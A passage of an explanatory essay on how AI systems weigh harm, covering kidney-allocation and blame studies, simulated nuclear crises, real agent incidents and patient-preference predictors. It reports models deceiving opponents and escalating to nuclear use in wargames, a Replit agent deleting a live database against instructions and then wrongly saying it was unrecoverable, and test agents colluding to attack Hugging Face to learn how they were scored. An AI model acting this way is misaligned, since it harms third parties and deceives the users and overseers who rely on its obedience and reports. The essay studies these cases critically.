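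Models also diverged from people mainly in cases where people disagreed with each other. When one patient had every advantage, more than 90% of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. In contested cases, most models often favoured the patient whom most people did not choose. For example, they gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to how long a patient had been waiting. That could be a defensible way to allocate kidneys.

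When given the option of flipping a coin, people took it fairly often in every kind of case, whereas most models almost never did. Dickerson and colleagues also tried other ways of expressing indecision, including "I need more information", and the models rarely chose those either. This is discouraging for valuation, because a model that doesn't ask for more information will have to guess whatever it hasn't been told about a patient.

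The models' answers also varied very little. About 17% of human answers went against the majority's choice, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's. Dickerson and colleagues see a risk that a model will present one contested view as the authoritative one. A fair system should arguably treat similar patients alike, and some of the human variation is probably noise. But if hundreds of hospitals used the same model, the same weighting would apply to every patient, and no doctor with a different view would balance it.

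The researchers then trained four small models (Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, from 2024 and 2025) on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. After training, the best of them, Qwen3 14B, predicted 77% of people's other choices, up from 58%. A decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, predicted 78%. The decision tree was never trained on text about illness or family, so its result illustrates the facsimile problem, which is that a program can match people's choices without any of the understanding people bring to them.

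Training also taught the models to express indecision, but more than 60% of their undecided answers came in cases where the person had made a choice. They also missed over 75% of the cases where the person had been undecided.

### Holding patients responsible

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (August 2026), Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce looked more closely at one moral consideration, whether a patient's unhealthy habit counts against him. In their scenario, Patient A and Patient B both need a kidney, and whoever doesn't get it will probably die within a year. They are alike except that Patient B smokes, drinks heavily, abuses drugs or eats badly, which can damage the kidneys.

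The researchers put the question to 12 models and compared the answers with those of people in an earlier study. The models came out between December 2024 and April 2026:

- Llama 3.3 (2024)
- Llama 4 Scout, gpt-oss-120b and Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025)
- GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 (2026)

They ran seven of these both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 19 versions in all.

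| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Patient B is responsible for the habit (1 to 5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| He is responsible for his kidney failure (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| He is responsible for not being selected (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.37 |
| It would be unfair to decide on the basis of his habit (1 to 7) | 3.90 | 5.61 |
| Would choose between the patients at random | 29% | 83% |

The models judged responsibility much as people did. With reasoning switched on, their average ratings were statistically indistinguishable from people's on all three questions. But 68% of people gave the kidney to Patient A, while models gave it to him in 9% of answers with reasoning and 25% without. Hosseini and colleagues call this the *judgment-consequence gap*.

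This result seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which models almost never flipped a coin. The researchers attribute the difference to the scenario. Wording doesn't explain it, because they got the same result when they called the option "flip a coin". In the version where the models had to choose, Patient B has given up his habit, and his doctor expects him to recover as well and live as long as Patient A. That leaves no medical reason to prefer one patient, only blame. In the earlier study, a patient's drinking could also have been a sign of how well he would do after the transplant.

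### A fault or a medical norm

The strongest defence of the models is that blame and treatment are separate matters. A surgeon may be certain that a drunk driver caused a crash and still operate on him first if his injuries are worse. Many writers on medical ethics hold that patients with equal need and equal prospects deserve equal chances, which a lottery provides. On that view, the models' choices need no correction. Those choices were also consistent with the models' answers that it was unfair to use Patient B's habit against him. People's average answer on fairness was almost neutral, so some of those who gave the kidney to Patient A may not have been confident that it was right. Hosseini and colleagues don't endorse either side, and note that there is no consensus that hospitals should take such behaviour into account.

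The models' written reasoning fits this defence. When a model had rated Patient B highly responsible but chose at random, it usually acknowledged his responsibility in its reasoning and then set it aside for the sake of fairness. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the models have a stable commitment to fair procedure, rather than just a habit of avoiding controversy learned from RLHF. I would put less weight on that evidence than they do, because of the facsimile problem. A model whose training rewarded it for sounding impartial would probably also call discrimination unfair, choose at random, and write a justification to match.

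The gap between a model's stated judgements and its recommendations is more clearly a fault when it misleads the person using the model. If a model's output describes a patient as responsible for his illness, a doctor may assume that its recommendation takes this into account. If her hospital had decided, after public consultation, that patients' behaviour should count a little, the model might not apply that policy, and she might not notice. Showing her which rule the model is using could prevent most of this harm.

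Some of the exceptions are also hard to defend on any principle. GPT-5.4 mini gave the kidney to Patient B in about 20% of its answers, compared with 3% of human answers, although nothing in the scenario gives him a better claim than Patient A. Llama 4 Scout, by contrast, gave it to Patient A almost every time, which is a recognisable view.

A better way to tell whether a model is following a principle or a habit is to change the facts and see whether its answer changes accordingly, as the roadmap recommends. Hosseini and colleagues made several such changes. In a version where the models only rated responsibility, the researchers varied whether Patient B had given up his habit after the diagnosis. If he had, the models' ratings of his responsibility for missing out on the kidney fell by 0.89 points on the five-point scale, and people's fell by 0.79. Neither group thought that stopping made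 him much less responsible for the habit itself, which is a sensible distinction.

The models' answers depended more than people's on what Patient B could have known. If neither he nor most people around him had easy access to information about the risk, the models' answers put much less blame on him, while people's answers hardly changed. Without reasoning, the models gave Patient A the kidney in 37% of answers when Patient B had known the risk and in 13% when he couldn't easily have found out. It made little difference to the models' answers whether he had lacked the information or had heard from a person or an AI system that the habit was safe. Here the models' answers look more careful than the public's, since it is odd to blame someone fully for a danger he had no way of knowing about.

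Finally, to vary the consequences, the researchers replaced the kidney with a hip operation, where smoking doesn't cause the disease but makes infections and slow healing more likely. Someone who ignores blame but counts medical benefit might lean towards the non-smoker. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning had always chosen at random for kidneys and for a lung cancer drug, but it picked the non-smoker for 85% of the hip operations. Across all the models, the share of answers that favoured the non-smoker rose only to 23%, from 16% for kidneys and 12% for lung cancer, and the rise was not statistically significant. Patient B had already stopped smoking in this version, so the remaining medical difference may have been too small to matter. The result doesn't settle whether most of these models weigh consequences or just strongly prefer lotteries.

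Both kidney studies are limited as comparisons with people. Their human participants were mostly from Western countries, and views about blame vary between cultures. Real hospitals also have to consider other factors, such as whether the donor's tissue matches the patient's.

More importantly, neither study includes any information about what the patients want. Both assume that all the patients want the kidney equally badly. Giving two people equal chances is one way of giving their lives equal weight, so the models that chose at random showed a kind of concern, at least in their answers. But a model could divide its concern fairly between patients and still be unable to tell whether a particular man would rather keep his voice or live two years longer. The benchmarks test at most whether a model mentions his priorities.

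All these tests also rely on what a model writes in answer to a moral question. Hosseini and colleagues cite several studies of a *value-action gap*, in which models' choices in concrete scenarios differed from the values they stated. Even those choices had no effect on anything, whereas each decision by an agent at work or in a simulated nuclear crisis changes what happens next.

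## How AI agents weigh harm in simulated crises and real incidents

Sometimes an agent can spare people from harm only by losing a game or leaving a task unfinished. Its choice in these cases is better evidence of whether it cares about them than its answer to a question about allocating kidneys fairly.

### Three models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put three language models in charge of two invented rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The countries resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has better technology and more warheads, and the other has a much larger army.

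Each turn had three steps:

1. *Reflect*: the model assesses the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's honesty.
2. *Forecast*: it predicts the opponent's next action.
3. *Decide*: it announces an intention in public and chooses an action in private. The two don't have to match.

Both players moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each action a number, which the models couldn't see. Returning all forces to their starting positions was 0, the first limited use of a nuclear weapon was 450, and full-scale nuclear war was 1,000.

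The player who took the more aggressive action usually gained territory, and gained more when the difference between the two actions was larger. A lead of five points won the game outright. Fighting wore down each side's forces, but civilian deaths did not lower a player's score. A player that held back to protect civilians could therefore expect to lose territory.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
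|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicting the opponent's action | 85 | 149 | 97 |
| Share of its games in which it reached 450 or more | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Average action without a deadline | 187 | 183 | 78 |
| Average action with a deadline | 198 | 180 | 200 |
| Wins against other models without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

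Claude made the best predictions, and it also reached the nuclear level in the largest share of its games. Its forecasts helped it see how far it could push an opponent. Its mild actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but 70% of its actions between 200 and 500 went further than it had announced. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust in order to exploit it. If he is right, Claude used its ability to predict its opponents' reactions to deceive them.

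### What happened in 95% of the games

Published accounts disagree about what Payne's most quoted figure, 95%, measures. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it in the headline to nuclear signalling, meaning threats and displays. Tangermann's *Something Very Alarming Happens When You Give AI the Nuclear Codes* reports that at least one tactical nuclear weapon went off in 95% of the games.

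In Payne's paper, at least one side made nuclear signals in all 21 games, and both sides did so in 20 of them (95%). At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning a strike on a military target, in 95% of the games. Payne writes that use was less common than signalling, which is true of the individual models. GPT-5.2, for example, signalled in 93% of its games and reached the level of tactical use in 64%.

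The second 95% may be slightly too high. It appears to count every action numbered 450 or more, including two, at 850 and 950, that only threaten a larger attack. Payne notes that such threats came before any nuclear use on three occasions. Even if neither side later used a nuclear weapon in those games, the weapons would still have been used in 17 of the 21. In the one game that stayed well below nuclear use, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

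Full-scale nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a random accident in the simulation replaced its nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. No model picked any of the eight concessions, even the one limited to symbolic gestures of restraint. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

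### The effect of a deadline

In nine games, the models were told only that play would stop after 40 turns. The other 12 games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. Deadlines made little difference to how aggressively Claude and Gemini played, but GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in all of its games with a deadline, compared with 17% of those without one.

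In one of these games, over a mining concession for rare minerals, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. Its reasoning described nuclear use as extremely dangerous but the alternative as "certain strategic defeat". It launched a limited nuclear strike and won the concession.

GPT-5.2 could have changed its behavior this way while still giving weight to the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player values winning at 10 and counts a nuclear strike as a loss of 6. Early in a game, restraint leaves it a 50% chance of winning, worth 5. A strike raises the chance to 80% but is worth only 8 − 6 = 2, so the player holds back. On the last turn, restraint means certain defeat and is worth 0, while the strike is still worth 2, so the player strikes even though it still counts the harm as a loss of 6.

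GPT-5.2 would have to count the strike as a loss of more than 8 to hold back on the last turn as well. The losing side in the mining game faced economic disadvantage and outdated technology, which few people would think justified starting a nuclear war. So GPT-5.2's restraint in the longer games may have reflected a real concern about escalation, but one that it gave far too little weight.

Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the rest of the scenarios. Two of the four scenarios with deadlines also threatened the player with destruction. According to the instructions in one, the side that struck first would probably survive. In another, the model read that the nuclear taboo "exists for good reason" but that all options must be considered when the alternative is national annihilation. A model that escalated after reading this was partly doing what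 the text suggested. The mining scenario is more worrying because it contained nothing so extreme.

### Whether the models understood the stakes

In *Shall we play a game?*, a summary for general readers, Payne (2026) reports that the models showed little sense of horror at the prospect of nuclear war, although they had received reminders of its devastating effects. Tong Zhao, a nuclear security expert at Princeton University who had no part in the study, suggested to New Scientist that the reason might go beyond a lack of emotion, and that models "may not understand 'stakes' as humans perceive them" (quoted in Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time*). Tangermann's article changes "may not" to "unable to", which is a much stronger claim.

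Zhao uses "stakes" to mean everything people could lose in a nuclear war, so his suggestion is mainly about valuation. It doesn't depend on whether the model has anything to lose.

The models' written reasoning supports him less than their choices do. In the same mining scenario, Gemini threatened to launch its nuclear weapons at the other country's "population centers" unless that country stopped all operations. The threat makes sense as leverage only if those deaths would matter enormously to the other government, so Gemini's output reflected how bad the outcome would be for the other side. In another game, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", and it threatened the enemy's cities on the same turn. Patient EVR could also describe a danger accurately and then fail to avoid it.

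GPT-5.2 came closer to showing concern. In games without deadlines, its reasoning repeatedly mentioned avoiding nuclear war, and it kept to that aim even though it lost every such game against another model. When it planned nuclear strikes, it restricted them to military targets and tried to avoid cities. In one game it chose several such tactical strikes, and the accident rule turned them into a full-scale nuclear war.

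But a player that refuses to escalate can still fail to protect people if its forecasts are wrong. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate how aggressive its opponents would be, and its opponents learned that they could escalate with little risk of a response. In one game, Claude was already using nuclear weapons while GPT-5.2 was still issuing warnings.

The accidents affected 46 turns across 18 games, and only the player concerned knew that the escalation was unintended. The instructions included a suggestion that this player consider telling its opponent. No model did, and some planned to benefit from looking reckless. The opponent might have taken the explanation for a lie, but offering it was one of the easiest ways to reduce the danger, and a player that gave much weight to millions of deaths should have tried it at least once.

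Payne also warns against assuming that human leaders would do better. The taboo against using nuclear weapons has lasted since 1945, but people can only study crises that ended without nuclear war. The taboo may have survived because no leader has yet faced enough pressure to break it.

### Objections to the simulation

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) think people have read too much into wargames between language models. They see wargames as a way to study human judgement, so a game between language models provides evidence about those models and almost none about how people would fight a nuclear war. That is a good objection to using models as substitutes for generals, but it doesn't affect the question of how the models themselves weigh harm.

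Models may escalate in simulated nuclear crises because they learn about nuclear strategy from published texts, which cover threats and resolve at length but backing down or accepting defeat much less. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing them, and they voice their doubts only in private. A model trained on this material would learn a distorted picture of how leaders weigh the harm.

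Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, who has run similar experiments, suspects much the same. According to The Decoder, she told Politico that it is "almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation". Her team points out that crises that end peacefully get less detailed coverage than wars.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) offer a different explanation. They simulated a crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, and let the models set their own goals. The models staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided war again when League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. In a third version, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons. This suggests that the objective matters more than the model's disposition. But League and Dawson ran each version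 only a few times, and their models could write any move instead of choosing from a menu, so they don't know which difference from Payne's study mattered.

Neither explanation is enough alone. Payne's three models faced the same rules and had presumably learned from much of the same literature, but GPT-5.2's average action in the games without deadlines was less than half as aggressive as the others'. Payne suspects that RLHF taught it restraint that only extreme pressure could overcome. (Panda and Reddie describe his hypothesis as being that RLHF makes models escalate, which is nearly the reverse.)

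An older experiment by Rivera and colleagues is consistent with Payne's suspicion. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes how they had models play eight countries through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. All five models tended to escalate. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, did so most. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI lists the others as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, all of which are now several generations old.

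If League and Dawson are even partly right, whoever writes the objective largely decides how much weight a model gives to harm. An instruction to win a territorial dispute doesn't mention civilians, so a model can follow it faithfully without considering harm to them. People would usually expect a human general to understand that the instruction had limits.

The most important objection is that the victims in a simulated crisis aren't real. People who would never hurt anyone launch missiles in video games because they know this. A model may likewise respond as it would to fiction, in which case its choices are little evidence of how it would treat real people. League and Dawson note that human players also have a bias towards action in wargames that they wouldn't have in reality.

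Comparing models with people in the same kind of game avoids part of this problem, since the deaths are imaginary for both. Payne cites Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who gave national security experts and language models a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were strongly affected by small changes in the scenario, and failed to take proper account of differences between opponents. This comparison is better evidence of a problem than the nuclear games alone, but it concerns models from 2024 or earlier and doesn't show how either group would behave in a real crisis. Payne's study had no human players, so it can't show whether 95% is high for this game.

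### A false report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* relays more details from their story. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo, which the chatbot misidentified. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard report. The military planned to send armed personnel aboard, and aircraft were already in the air. One source called the report "entirely false". The account rests on unnamed sources, and neither the command nor the Pentagon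 had issued a statement.

The chatbot got a fact wrong; it didn't choose to risk a war. Caring about the sailors would not have revealed what was in the ship, but someone who understood what might follow would have checked the finding more carefully or made its uncertainty obvious. Claude did something similar in one of Payne's games, when it was told that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack. It reasoned that acting on flawed intelligence could cause the war it was trying to prevent, and it opened by returning its forces to their starting positions. Claude's task was to decide what to do, whereas the analyst had asked the chatbot only about a cargo, and an adviser that answers a narrow question may never consider the consequences of its answer.

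Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology industry worries about machines with evil intentions but pays little attention to this case, in which people supervised the system throughout. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, also argue that current systems could amplify human blind spots, speed up a crisis and overwhelm leaders with information. If so, the reviewers' concern for human life may not help much, because they will have less time to act and worse information.

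### A deleted database and a break-in

Agents can also do harm directly. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. He reported that it deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies, after he had told it to make no changes without his permission. When he questioned it, the agent's output described the deletion as a catastrophic failure and attributed it to panic. The agent also incorrectly told him that he couldn't recover the data.

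The agent described the harm well, but only after the event and in reply to an angry customer. A language model can produce a plausible confession or excuse from the conversation so far, so the word "panic" doesn't show that anything like panic took place, and the apology doesn't show that the agent had considered the people in the database before deleting it. Lemkin's instruction should have been enough to stop the agent even if it had no idea what the records were worth to anyone. The failure was therefore partly a failure to obey, and a system can obey without caring about the people affected. Restricting the agent's access to live data would have prevented the damage even if it neither obeyed nor cared.

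The incidents of 2026 were larger. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' networks during tests. In the best-known incident, in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

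METR concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. That would explain the attack without assuming that they wished to hurt Hugging Face or its users. Biddle compares the tests to a guided missile that veers off course after people launch it. Mapping Ignorance's *The 'WarGames' problem* (2026) argues that AI agents don't "go rogue" at all.

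The absence of malice is little reassurance, however, because an agent trying to find out how it will be scored will still harm people whenever they are in the way, unless it gives their interests some weight or something outside it prevents the harm. As in Payne's games, the score was a proxy, and harm to the people affected by the attack didn't count towards it.

The 500 or so agents that didn't join the attack may have been busy with something else or never have seen the messages about it, so their staying out doesn't show that they were more concerned than the agents that joined. It would be evidence of concern only if their reasoning gave the harm to Hugging Face as a reason for staying out, and if they stayed out even when joining would have helped them.

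### Reading concern from a transcript

A transcript can show whether an agent's reasoning mentioned the people it might hurt. An agent whose reasoning never mentions them may not have noticed them, but the omission doesn't prove this. A person can avoid stepping on someone's foot without thinking about it in words, and training could likewise make a model avoid some harms without writing down why.

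It is harder to tell whether the models' written reasoning affected their decisions, because the facsimile problem applies to reasoning as much as to moral verdicts. Payne's design helps a little, because the models had to write their assessment and forecast before choosing an action, so these can't be excuses invented afterwards. He found mixed evidence that the reasoning mattered. For example, Claude treated threatening cities as acceptable in its reasoning but destroying them as going too far, and it never went beyond the threat in any of its 14 games. But in the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 often accurately described its worsening position and then carried on as before.

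A false belief can also look like a lack of concern. If an agent in a security test mistakes a real company's computers for part of the exercise, it may attack them without expecting to harm real people, even if it gives plenty of weight to such harm. That agent would need better information about whether the computers are real. An agent that knew they were real and attacked them anyway would need a different remedy.

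A single transcript can't show which of these explanations is right, but researchers could change only the harm from one run to the next, much as they changed the facts of the kidney cases. In Payne's game, the disputed territory could be empty desert in one version and contain a large city in another. In a test like Lemkin's accident, the database could hold invented names in one version and the only copy of patients' medical records in another, while the agent's instructions and reward for finishing stayed the same. If the agent mentions the patients in its reasoning but deletes their records just as often as the invented names, the patients didn't affect its choice.

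## Predicting what a particular patient would want

Changing whose records an agent might delete can show whether it gives weight to the harm, but not whether it knows how bad the harm would be for a particular person. To test that, researchers need to compare the system's estimate with the person's own answer. Studies of patients who may one day be unable to speak for themselves have collected thousands of such answers.

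Patients in a coma or with severe dementia can't choose their own treatment. Some people set out what they would want in an *advance directive*, but *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most don't, and that a directive often fails to cover the situation that arises. A relative or another *surrogate* then usually has to choose. The surrogate is supposed to make the choice the patient would have made, which is called *substituted judgment*. As *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains, this combines a question of fact (what would the patient have decided?) with a moral claim that others should follow that decision. Experiments can test answers to the factual question.

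### How often relatives are right

A patient in a coma can't confirm whether a surrogate's answer is right, so researchers ask people who can still answer. They describe an imagined illness to a patient and ask what treatment he would want, then separately ask his surrogate to predict what he said. In one scenario, the patient has spent months in a coma on a breathing machine after a stroke and will probably not wake up. The researchers ask whether he would want doctors to try to revive him if his heart stopped.

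Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of 16 studies of how well surrogates predict what patients would want. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than the next of kin the law would appoint, and several studies found that doctors did worse than either. A more recent collection of studies, in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, has a median accuracy of 71% and a range from 33% to 100%.

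Discussing a patient's preferences beforehand improves surrogates' predictions less than one might expect. Shalowitz's review found no improvement, and *I Wish I Knew* reports that such conversations seem only to make surrogates less likely to answer "don't know". But in a 1994 study of 50 patient-surrogate pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate, and a 1997 study of 60 pairs found the same for surrogates who had listened to the patient talk about his values with a researcher.

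Even 68% may overstate what relatives know about the patient. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 patients and their surrogates about treatments for a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time, but 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug. Anybody could have scored 97.5% by saying yes for every patient. The study's counts imply the same for two of its other choices:

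| Choice | Surrogates' accuracy | Accuracy of giving everyone the majority's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Drug or an operation to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| Drug or a clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% |

A statistic called *kappa* corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if surrogates were paired with patients at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than random pairing. In the first choice, patients and surrogates each said yes 97.5% of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.975² + 0.025², or about 0.951. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. For a fourth choice, which involved a more complicated trial, kappa was −0.02.

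*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that surrogates predict patients' preferences no better than chance. That is true of the fourth choice, but it seems too strong as a general claim, since 68% accuracy is well above 50%. Still, a wife who correctly predicts what her husband would want may only be predicting what most people would want.

### Predicting from similar people

If the majority's answer does so well, a computer could supply it. Shalowitz and colleagues tried a very simple rule, based on surveys of the American public. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and doesn't want it otherwise. On the scenarios for which they had suitable data, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. (Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios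 were easier.)

The rule uses no information about the patient as a person. In one of the surveys behind it, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a hopeless coma. In that case the rule is right about three people in four and wrong about the rest, even if they have clearly told their families what they want. A surrogate with the same accuracy might recognise some patients in this minority but misjudge some in the majority.

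Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version in 2014, the *patient preference predictor*. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how it would work:

1. Researchers survey a large number of people about their age, religion, education, health, values and experiences, and about what treatment they would want in various imagined situations.
2. A statistical model learns which characteristics go with which choices.
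3. When a patient can no longer decide, a doctor enters his characteristics and his medical situation.
4. The model gives the probability that he would want the treatment.

Shalowitz and colleagues give the example of a 70-year-old Native American man with a doctorate and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. In their view, if 90% of similar people would refuse antibiotics, that is strong evidence that he would too. The prediction could inform his family's decision or, more radically, replace it. People could also say in an advance directive which of these uses they would prefer.

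### A model of one patient

Critics objected that a man's education and ancestry aren't his reasons for refusing antibiotics. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) proposed using a language model, an idea its supporters call the P4. Developers would *fine-tune* an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of texts, in this case ones written by the patient or about him. These could include emails, blog posts, health records, questionnaires and interviews. The family or doctor would then describe the medical situation and ask what he would choose.

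*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model predicts that John would not want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate with his family, and cites an email from 1990 in which he said so after a friend's father had a stroke. The family can read the email and decide how much it still counts. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of the researchers behind the proposal, told Stacey Kusterbeck that surrogates and doctors could consult the predictions and "give them some weight".

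The proposal raises privacy concerns. Earp and colleagues answer that people could consent in advance to the use of their data, and a hospital could run the model on its own computers. Critics also doubt that social media posts show what somebody values, since people choose what to display. Earp and colleagues point out that people may also try to look good when they fill in an advance directive.

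### Tests on resuscitation and cancer treatment

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Georg Starke and colleagues, presented the first working version of a predictor that learns from data. The team used answers from 1,811 people in the Swiss part of a European survey on ageing to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, a second added facts that a hospital would probably have on record, and a third added information about personal preferences. Accuracy reached 70.6%, and all three models predicted the participants' choices more accurately than their partners did.

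Other details come from Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, in which a doctor and an AI researcher discuss the study from memory. They recall that the partners were about 58% accurate, that the demographic model was more than 60% accurate, and that many partners answered "don't know". If the study counted those answers as wrong, the comparison put the partners at a disadvantage, because the program always had to answer. Basic facts such as age and sex predicted people's choices better than their values did.

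To judge the model's 70.6% accuracy, we need to know how many participants wanted CPR. If 60% did, answering yes for everybody would be right 60% of the time, and the model would be about 11 points better. If 70% did, the model would be less than one point better.

Unlike the Swiss study, *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues) used a language model. It tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, whose answers were generated from those of real people with a history of cancer. Each question offered two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of living a long time, limits on health, and price. After seeing 28 of a patient's answers, GPT-4 predicted 20 others with 70.5% accuracy. When it saw only five, its accuracy was 53%, barely better than chance.

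Its predictions were more accurate when the two treatments differed more obviously. That is somewhat reassuring, because a mistake matters less when the options are nearly equal in value, as with the patient whose *w* was 0.79. An accuracy figure alone doesn't reflect this, because a wrong guess about a close decision counts the same as a wrong guess about someone who would have hated the treatment.

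The result is weaker evidence about individual patients than it appears. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, by the same research group, explains that the earlier data came from patients with similar preferences, and that it remained unclear whether a model could predict choices when patients differ. So GPT-4 may have learned what a typical patient wants.

Dickerson and colleagues gave language models 20 of a person's own choices about kidney allocation and asked them to predict the rest. The examples improved the predictions little or not at all. A small neural network trained on the same 20 choices reached 82% accuracy, so the choices contained information about the person that the language models failed to use.

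More encouragingly, Earp and colleagues cite a study in which interviews helped a language model predict people's attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy. They say this is close to how consistently people give the same answers two weeks apart. These predictions were not about medical choices, though. Some of the P4's developers work at the National University of Singapore, whose web page *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, from NUS Medicine, reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. Such agreement is weaker evidence than accurate prediction if participants saw the prototype's suggestions before they answered. In April 2026, Earp and colleagues wrote that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype.

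### Predicting how satisfied people are

When nobody can tell what a patient would have chosen, the usual alternative is to act in the patient's *best interests* by choosing whatever most promotes their overall wellbeing. An adviser then has to judge how good a life is for the person living it.

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on survey data from 64,000 people in 64 countries. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B received facts about each person, such as income, health and country, and predicted the person's life satisfaction on a ten-point scale. Their predictions were off by an average of 1.57 to 1.80 points, depending on the model, compared with 1.37 for ordinary regression, a much simpler statistical method. The gap between regression and the worst model was about as large as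 the effect of losing a job or getting married on life satisfaction.

Regression had an advantage, because it had learned from other people's answers to the same survey. The models are also small and now old. The pattern in their mistakes is more informative than the averages:

- They did worst with people who rated their satisfaction at 4 or less.
- They gave too little weight to income and to how free people felt, and too much to education.
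- They overestimated how much unemployment and poor health reduce satisfaction.
- They missed most of the differences between countries. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru were more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, and the models' predictions hardly reflected it.
- They did worse in poorer countries with less internet access, where income matters more to people's satisfaction than the models' predictions implied.

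A decision often matters most for the least satisfied people, so a low average error could hide serious mistakes about them.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that the models rely on similar wording instead of understanding. To test this, they gave the models fabricated research papers that linked life satisfaction to absurd things, such as hearing unicorn voices or having a dinosaur companion, then asked about cases whose wording lay between the two. The predictions of three models changed smoothly with the wording, as the researchers expected. This is weak evidence that the models lack understanding, because a person who had read only those papers would also have to rely on how similar the descriptions were. The survey results are better evidence, because there the models had real facts about people and weighed them wrongly.

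### Wishes that rest on a mistake

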